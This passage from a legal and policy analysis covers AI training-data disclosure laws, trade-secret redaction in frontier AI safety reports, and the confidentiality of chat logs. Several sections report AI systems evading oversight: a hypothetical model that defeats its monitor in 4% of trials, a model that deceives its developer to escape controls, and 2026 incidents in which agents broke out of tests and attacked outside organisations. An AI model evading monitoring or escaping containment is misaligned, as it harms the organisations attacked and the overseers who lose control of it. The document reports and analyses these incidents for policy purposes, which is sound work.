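- whether it used synthetic data, which software generates

Six of the twelve items begin with "whether", and a developer could answer most of those with a yes or no. Two more call for dates. The serious trade secret questions concern the first four, especially sources and size. As the lawyer Loring (2026) points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a developer doesn't have to post its model's weights, the model's architecture or the data themselves.

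California's AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft, and military or national security systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, contrasts it with SB 53, another California law, which lets frontier developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents. AB 2013 also applies to small companies and to those that release their model weights.

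California's statute also doesn't define "high-level summary". A developer could write that it used "public internet data" or name a thousand websites, and either might qualify. Sokhansanj reported that, as of January 2026, California's attorney general had issued no guidance and started no enforcement. The statute sets no penalty, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under the state's unfair competition law.

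### xAI's takings claim

xAI sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement against the company while the case continued. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their size, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. If competitors knew its sources, it argues, they would immediately acquire whatever they lacked.

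The bolder version of this claim is that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, an outright seizure for which California must pay however good its reasons. xAI argues that the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so a law that forces publication takes the entire property. Courts have usually found per se takings where a government occupied land or seized objects. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which anyone has won such a claim over a trade secret. He adds that xAI would have to show that the required summary contains the secret itself, not just clues to it. A company could say that it filters its data, for example, without revealing a new filtering method.

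xAI also makes the more conventional argument from *Penn Central*. It began developing models in the spring of 2023, while the bill appeared only in January 2024, so it says that it invested under laws that protected its secrets. Hattingh replies that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. In his view, a company entering a new and barely regulated industry in 2023 should have expected rules to follow.

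*Monsanto* seems less helpful to xAI than its frequent citations suggest. xAI relies on ordinary trade secret statutes and identifies no promise by California to keep training-data information confidential. The dates also weaken part of the claim. Grok-1 and Grok-2 came out before the governor signed AB 2013, but Grok-3 and Grok-4 followed in February and July 2025, when the law's twelve disclosure subjects were already public. For the later models, xAI's position resembles Monsanto's after 1978. xAI has a better argument for the earlier models because it had already released them and could no longer avoid the law by staying out of the market. Loring and Sokhansanj also think this retroactive reach could strengthen the claim.

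*Philip Morris* is a better precedent for xAI, although it doesn't bind courts in California. In that case too, the state, Massachusetts, wanted to publish the ingredients of products already on sale and had weak evidence that this would benefit the public. But Massachusetts required a list for each brand in order of quantity, which a chemist could use to start copying the product. California requires a summary that allows "general ranges", which would help a rival much less.

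### The speech and vagueness claims

xAI's claim under the First Amendment could affect many more laws. xAI argues that freedom of speech includes the freedom not to state facts, and that California is compelling it to speak on a subject of the state's choosing. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason and a law tightly fitted to it. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied strict scrutiny to a Californian law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation. xAI says the same standard should apply here. It also sees the exemptions for aircraft and security as favoritism toward certain viewpoints, an argument that Sokhansanj considers weak.

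California's supporters rely instead on *Zauderer* (1985), which allows a government to require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. xAI would limit this rule to advertising that might deceive consumers, or to speech that proposes a sale. Loring warns that a ruling adopting that limit could undermine disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, sided with California, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that laws that provide accurate information about commercial products should face only relaxed review.

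xAI's remaining claim is that the statute is too vague. The company says it can't tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages", or whether a "dataset" means a single website or the whole public internet. The statute also refers both to data used to "train" a system and to data used in its "development", which could include many datasets that the developer tried and rejected. These are fair complaints, and a short official guide could settle most of them. But they are hard to reconcile with the takings claim, because xAI will struggle to prove that the law requires it to disclose a trade secret if nobody knows how much detail the law requires.

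### Why xAI lost the first round

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March 2026. Loring reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI hadn't shown how its own datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". The Justia example is presumably the kind of generalization or hypothetical he meant. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) also discusses the ruling as one that involves both trade secret law and AI.

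A company can keep a secret out of the public record by filing the details under seal for the judge and the other side's lawyers, as companies in trade secret cases often do. xAI could still build a more specific record that way. The ruling decided only that xAI was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

The judge also found the speech and vagueness claims unlikely to succeed. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, for which strict scrutiny would be unusual. Accounts differ on the standard he applied. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that he used intermediate scrutiny, while Loring says he also used the more lenient *Zauderer* framework.

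xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. They appeared skeptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The drug-price precedent, about an Oregon law, isn't a perfect match. xAI had already distinguished it on the ground that disclosure there depended on a case-by-case judgment of the public's need, whereas AB 2013 requires disclosure from everyone.

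Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. In the meantime, AB 2013 remains in force and the proceedings before Judge Bernal are on hold. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so the constitutional claims may return for a full hearing whichever side wins.

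### An ingredients label or a recipe?

xAI compares its data secrets to the formula for Coca-Cola, and its opponents say that California merely wants an ingredients label, as Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, summarizes the dispute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label".

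The comparison to ingredient labels has legal precedent. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas rule that made a syrup company print the proportions of its ingredients on the can, and it rejected the idea that a manufacturer has a right to keep buyers ignorant of what they are buying. But such requirements don't always survive in court, and tobacco companies have challenged ingredient disclosure successfully. Modern food labels avoid much of the conflict with trade secrets because they are inexact. A soft drink's label can list "natural flavors" without revealing the famous part of the formula.

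A rival that knows which datasets an AI developer used still has to work out the proportions, the order of training and the filtering methods, much as a cook who knows the ingredients of a sauce still has to work out the quantities. The exception is when finding the dataset is itself the discovery. If a developer has found an obscure archive that makes its model unusually good at chemistry, the archive's name might be all a rival needs.

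xAI also argues that consumers have no use for the label. They want to know how well the model performs, and only competitors have the expertise to exploit a list of datasets. This underestimates who else would read it. Hattingh points out that collection dates can reveal where a model's knowledge is out of date, and that sources can help researchers judge whether somebody could have planted harmful material in the data. They can also show whether the model saw the questions of a test before taking it, which would make its score meaningless. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology adds parents, artists, and companies that need to know whether an AI product could expose them to lawsuits.

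Some of these benefits require far more detail than AB 2013 clearly demands. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suggests that removing certain training data may be the best safeguard against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a company has done it. That is a good reason to want information about filtering, but a company can cover the subject by writing "we filtered harmful material", which nobody can check. California's lawyers defend the law by stressing how little detail it requires, but requiring less detail also limits these benefits.

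### What the companies posted

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. Sokhansanj describes both as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". Popular AI reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. Readers can't tell from its summary which publisher's archive went into which model.

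xAI posted a summary too, in the same week that it sued. It also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. xAI calls the posting a precaution that reveals no trade secrets and says that California might find it insufficient. That leaves the company in an odd position, since so far it has neither given up a secret nor faced a demand for one.

Loring infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries that companies can comply without exposing valuable secrets, but no court has ruled on whether such general summaries comply. If California accepts them, xAI's takings claim becomes very weak, though the public learns little more than companies were already willing to disclose.

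The European Union is more specific. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, and in July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for it. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The main differences from California are these:

| Subject | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
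|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Sources or owners, at a "high level" | Names of the developer's crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) |
| Public datasets | Sources or owners, at a "high level" | Names of the large ones |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Whether it has licenses from copyright holders, and for which types of content |
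| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | One of three very broad ranges for each type of content |
| Copyright | Whether the data include protected material | How the developer respects owners who have opted out |
| User data | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer used customers' data, and from which of its services |
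| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Which models on the market generated it |

In an explicit compromise, the template requires developers to name many of the websites they scraped, which copyright holders want, but lets them keep the proportions of their training data secret from competitors. It also lets them describe many private datasets only in general terms. The summaries that OpenAI and xAI posted in California have similar headings but leave out most of the entries.

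Even the EU template has gaps for an individual artist. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. California's law might give her the name of a source and a range of dates to check, but it doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Under the EU template, she might find the large platform where she posts her drawings, but her own small website would probably fall outside the top 10%.

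### How much does the size of the data reveal?

The size of the training data shows why the level of detail in a disclosure matters. xAI claims this size as a trade secret, arguing that competitors could compare it with their own and work out what they lack. Developers measure text in tokens, or word fragments. Suppose a company trained a model on 40 trillion tokens, going through the data once.

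At the least detailed level, the company could publish a range. The top range for text in the EU template is "more than 10 trillion tokens". A frontier competitor would learn almost nothing from that, since it would have guessed as much, and a copyright holder would learn nothing about its own work.

The company could instead publish the exact total. Here a competitor gains something, because the total helps it estimate the size of the model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token:

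operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

If the competitor has estimated from the company's chips and the length of the training run that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, it can divide by 6 and by 40 trillion to get about 2 trillion weights. With only the range, it would know that the model had no more than about 8 trillion. The estimate would be rougher if the company had repeated some data, and in a design that uses only part of the model for each token, it would cover only the weights in use. Even so, the competitor would know roughly how the company divided its computing power between a bigger model and more data. A newspaper publisher can't tell from the same figure whether its articles were included.

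At the most detailed level, the company would publish the number of tokens from each named source. The publisher could then see that the company used, say, 2 billion tokens from its archive, and could cite that figure when asking for a license fee or suing. Loring expects that training-data summaries could give copyright plaintiffs information they have been struggling to get through the courts. The competitor would also gain most at this level, because it could see the whole mixture, including which unusual sources the company chose to include.

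The publisher doesn't need most of that table, though. It could decide whether to investigate from a list of sources without numbers, and if it sued, a court could order the company to disclose the amount in confidence. The competitor would see the names but would still have to find the proportions by experiment. For copyright purposes, a law could therefore require fairly complete lists of sources and accept very broad ranges for size. The developer would still lose the secrecy of any unusual source on the list, and xAI's strongest argument is that it has such sources, if it can produce the evidence.

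## Who checks what companies leave out of safety reports

California's training-data law has no exemption for trade secrets, but the newer laws on AI safety reports do. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish documents about the dangers of their models, but let them black out passages first. In California and New York, the law doesn't expressly give any official the right to read a missing passage and challenge its removal.

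### What companies must publish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute in an online archive of AI laws. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for and address catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and respond to accidents. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

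SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

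New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that she signed the amendments in March 2026 to bring the act into line with California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the new text, follows SB 53 almost word for word. One small difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

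Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit. No other American jurisdiction requires one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, a consensus on published frameworks is emerging, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

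The European Union relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send their full safety framework, and a report on each model, to the EU's AI Office. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a large-scale risk.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice |
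|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | July 2025, voluntary |
| What the public gets | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | The same | The same, plus a redacted copy of the yearly audit | Summaries, where necessary |
| What only government gets | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models; incident reports | The same | The same | Full frameworks and model reports; incident reports |
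| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Sensitive commercial information; anything that would weaken safeguards |
| Who may read the unredacted text | Nobody outside the company, by express right | The same, unless the regulator makes a new rule | The auditor | The AI Office |
| Who may contest a redaction | The attorney general, by suing | The attorney general, by suing | The attorney general, by suing; the auditor can report a breach | No procedure for the public |
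| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Developers in California send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of internal risks, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents, but it must anonymize and combine the information and omit anything that would compromise a trade secret. Readers may therefore learn how many serious incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

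### How a test result could disappear

A developer might use a cheap new testing method to check whether its model can get around the software that monitors it, and discover that the model succeeds in 4 of 100 trials by using a trick. The developer could black out the method as a trade secret and the trick as a danger to cybersecurity. Both claims might be honest, since a rival could copy the method from a one-sentence description and a criminal could use the trick.

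All three American laws require the developer to describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader in California might find a gap with a note such as "testing method withheld to protect trade secrets", while an auditor in Illinois or the AI Office in Brussels could read the whole passage.

The developer could also avoid the redaction rules by writing less, because the transparency report only has to summarize the assessments and their results. It could write only that it had tested the model's ability to evade monitoring and considered the risk acceptable. The 4% figure might then never appear, and because nothing was redacted, the developer wouldn't have to justify leaving it out. The main protection is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements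 that were reasonable and made in good faith.

This seems a bigger gap than redaction. A black bar at least shows a journalist or an official where to ask questions.

### Hattingh's objections, a year later

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, objected that under the draft bills of September 2025 in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, a company could lawfully hide a fact that the public needs to understand a danger. A test procedure can be a trade secret, and so can the fact that a company is pursuing a particular ability. If a competitor could reconstruct a new test from its basic premise, the developer could redact the entire procedure and still comply with the law.

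He also objected that companies could make doubtful trade secret claims. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when two parties dispute it. Until then, a company that doesn't want to publish an awkward passage has a strong incentive to call it a trade secret. If nobody can test the claim, the law in effect treats it as valid.

Both objections still hold for the enacted laws. None of the three states added an exception for facts that the public needs or a procedure for reviewing redactions. On government access, New York's law is now weaker than the draft Hattingh criticized. He noted that every bill except California's let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document, but he thought even this was inadequate because the request was optional. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the original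 New York bill gave the attorney general this access. The amended act leaves it out. New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but the act doesn't say whether those copies would be unredacted.

The attorneys general have some power over redactions. SB 53 allows a redaction only if it is "necessary", so an unnecessary one arguably breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. During the lawsuit, a court could order the developer to produce the full text. But the attorney general would first have to suspect an abuse after seeing only the redacted version and a brief explanation.

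An employee might supply the missing evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and Illinois has a similar rule. New York's amended act has no such protection, although its sponsor, Alex Bores, listed protecting employees who raise concerns as one of four aims when he introduced the original bill.

### What the Illinois auditor can do

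Illinois comes closest to having someone check the redactions. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets an auditor see the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the results.

These rules address part of Hattingh's criticism of the draft. He doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge ambiguous trade secret claims. The final act addresses their independence, but the expertise it requires is in AI model safety. An auditor who understands the monitoring test in the example may not know whether a court would protect the testing method as a trade secret.

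The developer can also make the auditor read the documents on its premises, forbid notes and impose confidentiality. It may redact the auditor's report too before sending it to the state and publishing it. An auditor who considered a redaction unjustified would have to record it if it was a material breach of the act. But the developer could black out the auditor's explanation if it repeated some of the secret.

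The act is unclear about whether officials can ever get the full audit report. It gives them access "with redactions", yet it exempts any *unredacted* report they hold from freedom-of-information requests. Perhaps the legislature expected some developers to hand one over voluntarily. A court might also order a developer to hand one over if the attorney general sued it.

### A public-interest exception and a way to challenge secrecy

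The first of Hattingh's two proposed changes is an exception to the trade secret exemption. A developer could not withhold a trade secret that the public needed in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The developer could still redact it on other grounds, such as national security. A legislature could also name things, such as model weights, that would always stay secret.

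In the example, the developer would have to publish its testing method only if readers couldn't understand the result without it. The 4% failure rate would be very hard to withhold. The trick would probably stay secret, because publishing it would help attackers.

The second change is a procedure for challenging redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could dispute them. The developer could then defend the redactions or suggest another way to inform the public, such as giving the failure rate and a general description of the test. Afterward, it would publish the revised document. The state could make these reviews optional or compulsory and could give the job to an independent agency.

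Companies in other industries already face this possibility. Hattingh cites federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking (pumping fluid underground to release oil or gas). If the government challenges a secrecy claim, the company must show that the information deserves protection. The chemical rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge. Some laws go further and override trade secret protection. California denies it to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can require disclosures about storage tanks that affect public health or the environment.

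Redactions in AI safety reports would be harder to review than a list of chemicals. Once a company names a chemical, an official can look up its known effects, but judging a redacted passage about a new test of an AI model takes a specialist who understands such tests, and these specialists are scarce. Developers could pay for hiring them, since New York and Illinois already charge developers for the cost of administering the states' laws.

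Hattingh considers the exception more important than the procedure, partly because of the takings test from *Monsanto*. If a state promises unlimited protection for trade secrets now, a company may later claim that it relied on the promise. That is a good reason to write the exception early, but three states have passed laws without it. They could still add one for future reports if they give companies fair warning.

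For safety reports, how omissions are checked probably matters more than which reasons for them are allowed. A description of how a safeguard failed is useful to both competitors and attackers, so a developer that could no longer withhold it as a trade secret could often claim it was a cybersecurity risk instead. Someone would have to read the omitted passage to know whether that claim was true.

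### How much would fuller reports cost?

These proposals assume that safety and secrecy often conflict. Another view is that the conflict is overstated, because developers could disclose much more with little harm to themselves. Knowing how many times a model evaded its monitor, or which organization tested it, would teach a rival almost nothing about how to build one. The wide spread of scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index somewhat supports this view.

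Hattingh expects his exception to matter only when the developer cannot find another way to inform the public and has no other ground for a redaction. If such cases are rare, the exception would burden companies little and they have little reason to oppose it, but if they are common, the public is missing a good deal of information about serious dangers. An official who could read the redactions in twenty or thirty reports would soon have a fair idea of how common they are.

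SB 53 grew out of "trust but verify", an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) outlined for the state's governor. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The report also cited the tobacco industry's lack of transparency as a failure California shouldn't repeat.

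*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed this approach a year after SB 53 passed. It calls the law "a critical first step" that can produce evidence for later policy, but concludes that California needs to develop its capacity to evaluate AI systems and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Some of those involved have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the outcome, including one author now at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports.

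So far, SB 53 relies much more on trusting AI companies than on verifying what they report. In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. They regulate who may audit an AI company, through a compulsory register and an optional state credential, but they don't require any company to hire an auditor. Companies have an incentive to hire one because an audit can reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm.

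### Dangerous behavior before anyone is hurt

If a developer discovers a "critical safety incident" between reports, SB 53 requires it to tell the state within 15 days, or to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition but allow only 72 hours.

The definition covers four kinds of event. Two require a death or injury, caused either by the developer losing control of a model or by an outsider gaining access to its weights. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as a high bar and mentions only these three kinds. The fourth requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic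 risk. It doesn't apply if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how much companies can leave out of safety reports. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that those tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months later.

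Neither episode is known to have injured anyone or caused damage anywhere near $1 billion. The Hugging Face attack might count as the fourth kind of incident if the agents deceived OpenAI to get out. Lawyers could argue about that, and about whether a hacking test is a test "designed to elicit this behavior". If the attack did count, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell California, or until about 23 July under a 72-hour rule. Either way, OpenAI's report to the state would have been confidential, and the public would still have depended on OpenAI or Hugging Face to disclose the attack.

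Federal law adds little. In a September 2026 explainer, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA found no general American requirement to disclose a model's dangerous behavior before it causes concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers while advertising its product as safe. A developer may have no clear duty to tell the public that its model lied to testers if no data leaked, nobody was harmed and investors were unaffected.

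The European Code sets a lower threshold for reporting some of these cases, but these reports also go to officials. Signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

California may widen its definition. After the summer's break-ins, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reports. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They call for wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which closely follows the governor's own account. Independent testers could see much of what companies now redact, but the published outline doesn't mention a right for the state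 or the public to challenge a redaction.

Congress could stop the states from going further. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed a different version in November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The original bill could stop a state from adopting either of Hattingh's remedies. Under Trahan's version a state could probably adopt both, though someone would have to decide whether forcing a company to reveal a secret made the law "more protective".

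## The confidentiality of what users type and what models answer

A safety report contains mostly the developer's own secrets, and a legislature can decide how many the developer must disclose. Usage logs are a harder case because most of the secrets in them belong to customers, customers' clients, and people mentioned in uploaded documents.

### Whose confidence a public log would break

AI companies promise their business customers confidentiality by contract, so a firm can type in a trade secret without losing it. If every prompt became public, a firm could type only what it was willing to tell its competitors. The bank in the takeover example would have to write its letter without AI or run a model on its own computers.

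Some customers ask for zero data retention because they don't want even the provider to keep a copy of their conversations. Nobody can then steal the conversations from the provider, and a court can't make the provider hand them over. In 2025 a court required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention. Misuse is harder to investigate under this arrangement because the provider has no logs to check. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) mention in *Clio*, a paper on Anthropic's tool for studying conversations, that even the company's safety investigations leave out some trusted organizations with such agreements. Full public transparency would have to forbid zero data retention, since otherwise there would be no record to publish.

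Lawyers also worry about attorney-client privilege, which lets a client refuse to reveal in court what they told a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice. It usually depends on keeping outsiders out of the conversation. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, although he had later sent them to his lawyers. This was partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and its terms of use allowed Anthropic to disclose what he typed. A law firm with a confidentiality contract is probably in a better position, but it could hardly claim privilege for a conversation it knew the provider would publish.

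With personal data, the person who types the prompt often isn't the person it describes. A doctor asks about a patient, or a woman asks about her husband's drinking. The user could consent to publication, but nobody has asked the patient or the husband, and European data protection law gives them rights over information about themselves whether or not they have ever used the model. (Officials use chatbots too, and some of what they type is a state secret.)

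### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

Courts have already had to decide how far users' privacy protects chat logs. The New York Times, other newspapers and many authors accuse OpenAI of training its models on their work without permission and of letting ChatGPT reproduce it. OpenAI replies that this is fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) follows the dispute over logs in the 16 combined lawsuits. The news publishers first asked for 120 million conversations out of the tens of billions that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

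Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that plan in November. Fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original, and conversations that don't quote a newspaper can still show whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading one. The publishers also couldn't have learned how common matches were from a set chosen by OpenAI. Law360, a legal news service, reports that Wang relied on existing court orders and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" of the sample to address privacy.

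OpenAI objected, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users have "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected them well enough: the sample was a tiny part of the whole, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted the other side's use of the logs. According to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the restrictions include an "attorneys' eyes only" rule, which stops the lawyers from sharing material with their own clients. Stein also distinguished chats from wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That is true of the person typing, but not of the patient or the husband. Stein was also deferring to Wang. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*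 quotes him as finding her orders "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", which doesn't mean he would have decided the same way.

*OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the publishers' accusations, reports that OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with so many deletions that the court called it unusable. On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If both orders count logs in the same way, they cover 108 million in total, not far short of the publishers' first request.

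In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles. The publishers say, in Сизов's summary, that an OpenAI privacy engineer testified in April that the company had assembled about 78 million de-identified conversations before the Times sued and had used them to measure how much its models copied. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting what it could search. If the publishers are right, OpenAI cited its users' privacy and the burden of the work to resist a task that it had already partly done. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New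 York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

The case offers little support for public logs. The protective order could not keep the conversations confidential if they were published on a website, and a complete log would also remove the protection that comes from disclosing only a small sample. De-identification would be the only safeguard left, and in this case the deletions seem to have removed much of what the lawyers needed to see.

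### Conversations that search engines found

ChatGPT lets a user create a public link to a conversation. In 2025 the sharing window also had a checkbox that let search engines find the conversation. At the end of July, Fast Company found almost 4,500 of these conversations through Google, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* reports that they included evaluations of job applicants, disclosures about mental health, confessions of crimes and proprietary software code.

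The search results didn't identify the users, but some of the conversations contained personal details, according to an Ars Technica report shared with a mailing list in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (Holburn, 2025). OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) quotes the company describing the feature as a "short-lived experiment".

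All of these users had consented by ticking a box, but OpenAI conceded that the feature gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Other companies sought less explicit consent. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's Grok gave no warning that a shared chat might become public, and that many users of Meta's AI app didn't realize that sharing a chat posted it to a public feed.

Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025) claims that more than 100,000 shared chats were already in the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages, when OpenAI asked Google to remove them from search results. Growtika is a marketing agency, so its count needs some caution, but copies of public pages do tend to survive. Users had chosen to show these conversations to at least one other person, whereas a complete log would also include the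 ones they never meant to show anybody.

### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification usually means software deletes names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, but the combination of the remaining details can still identify people. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Within days, New York Times reporters had traced one number to a widow in Georgia by reading her searches.

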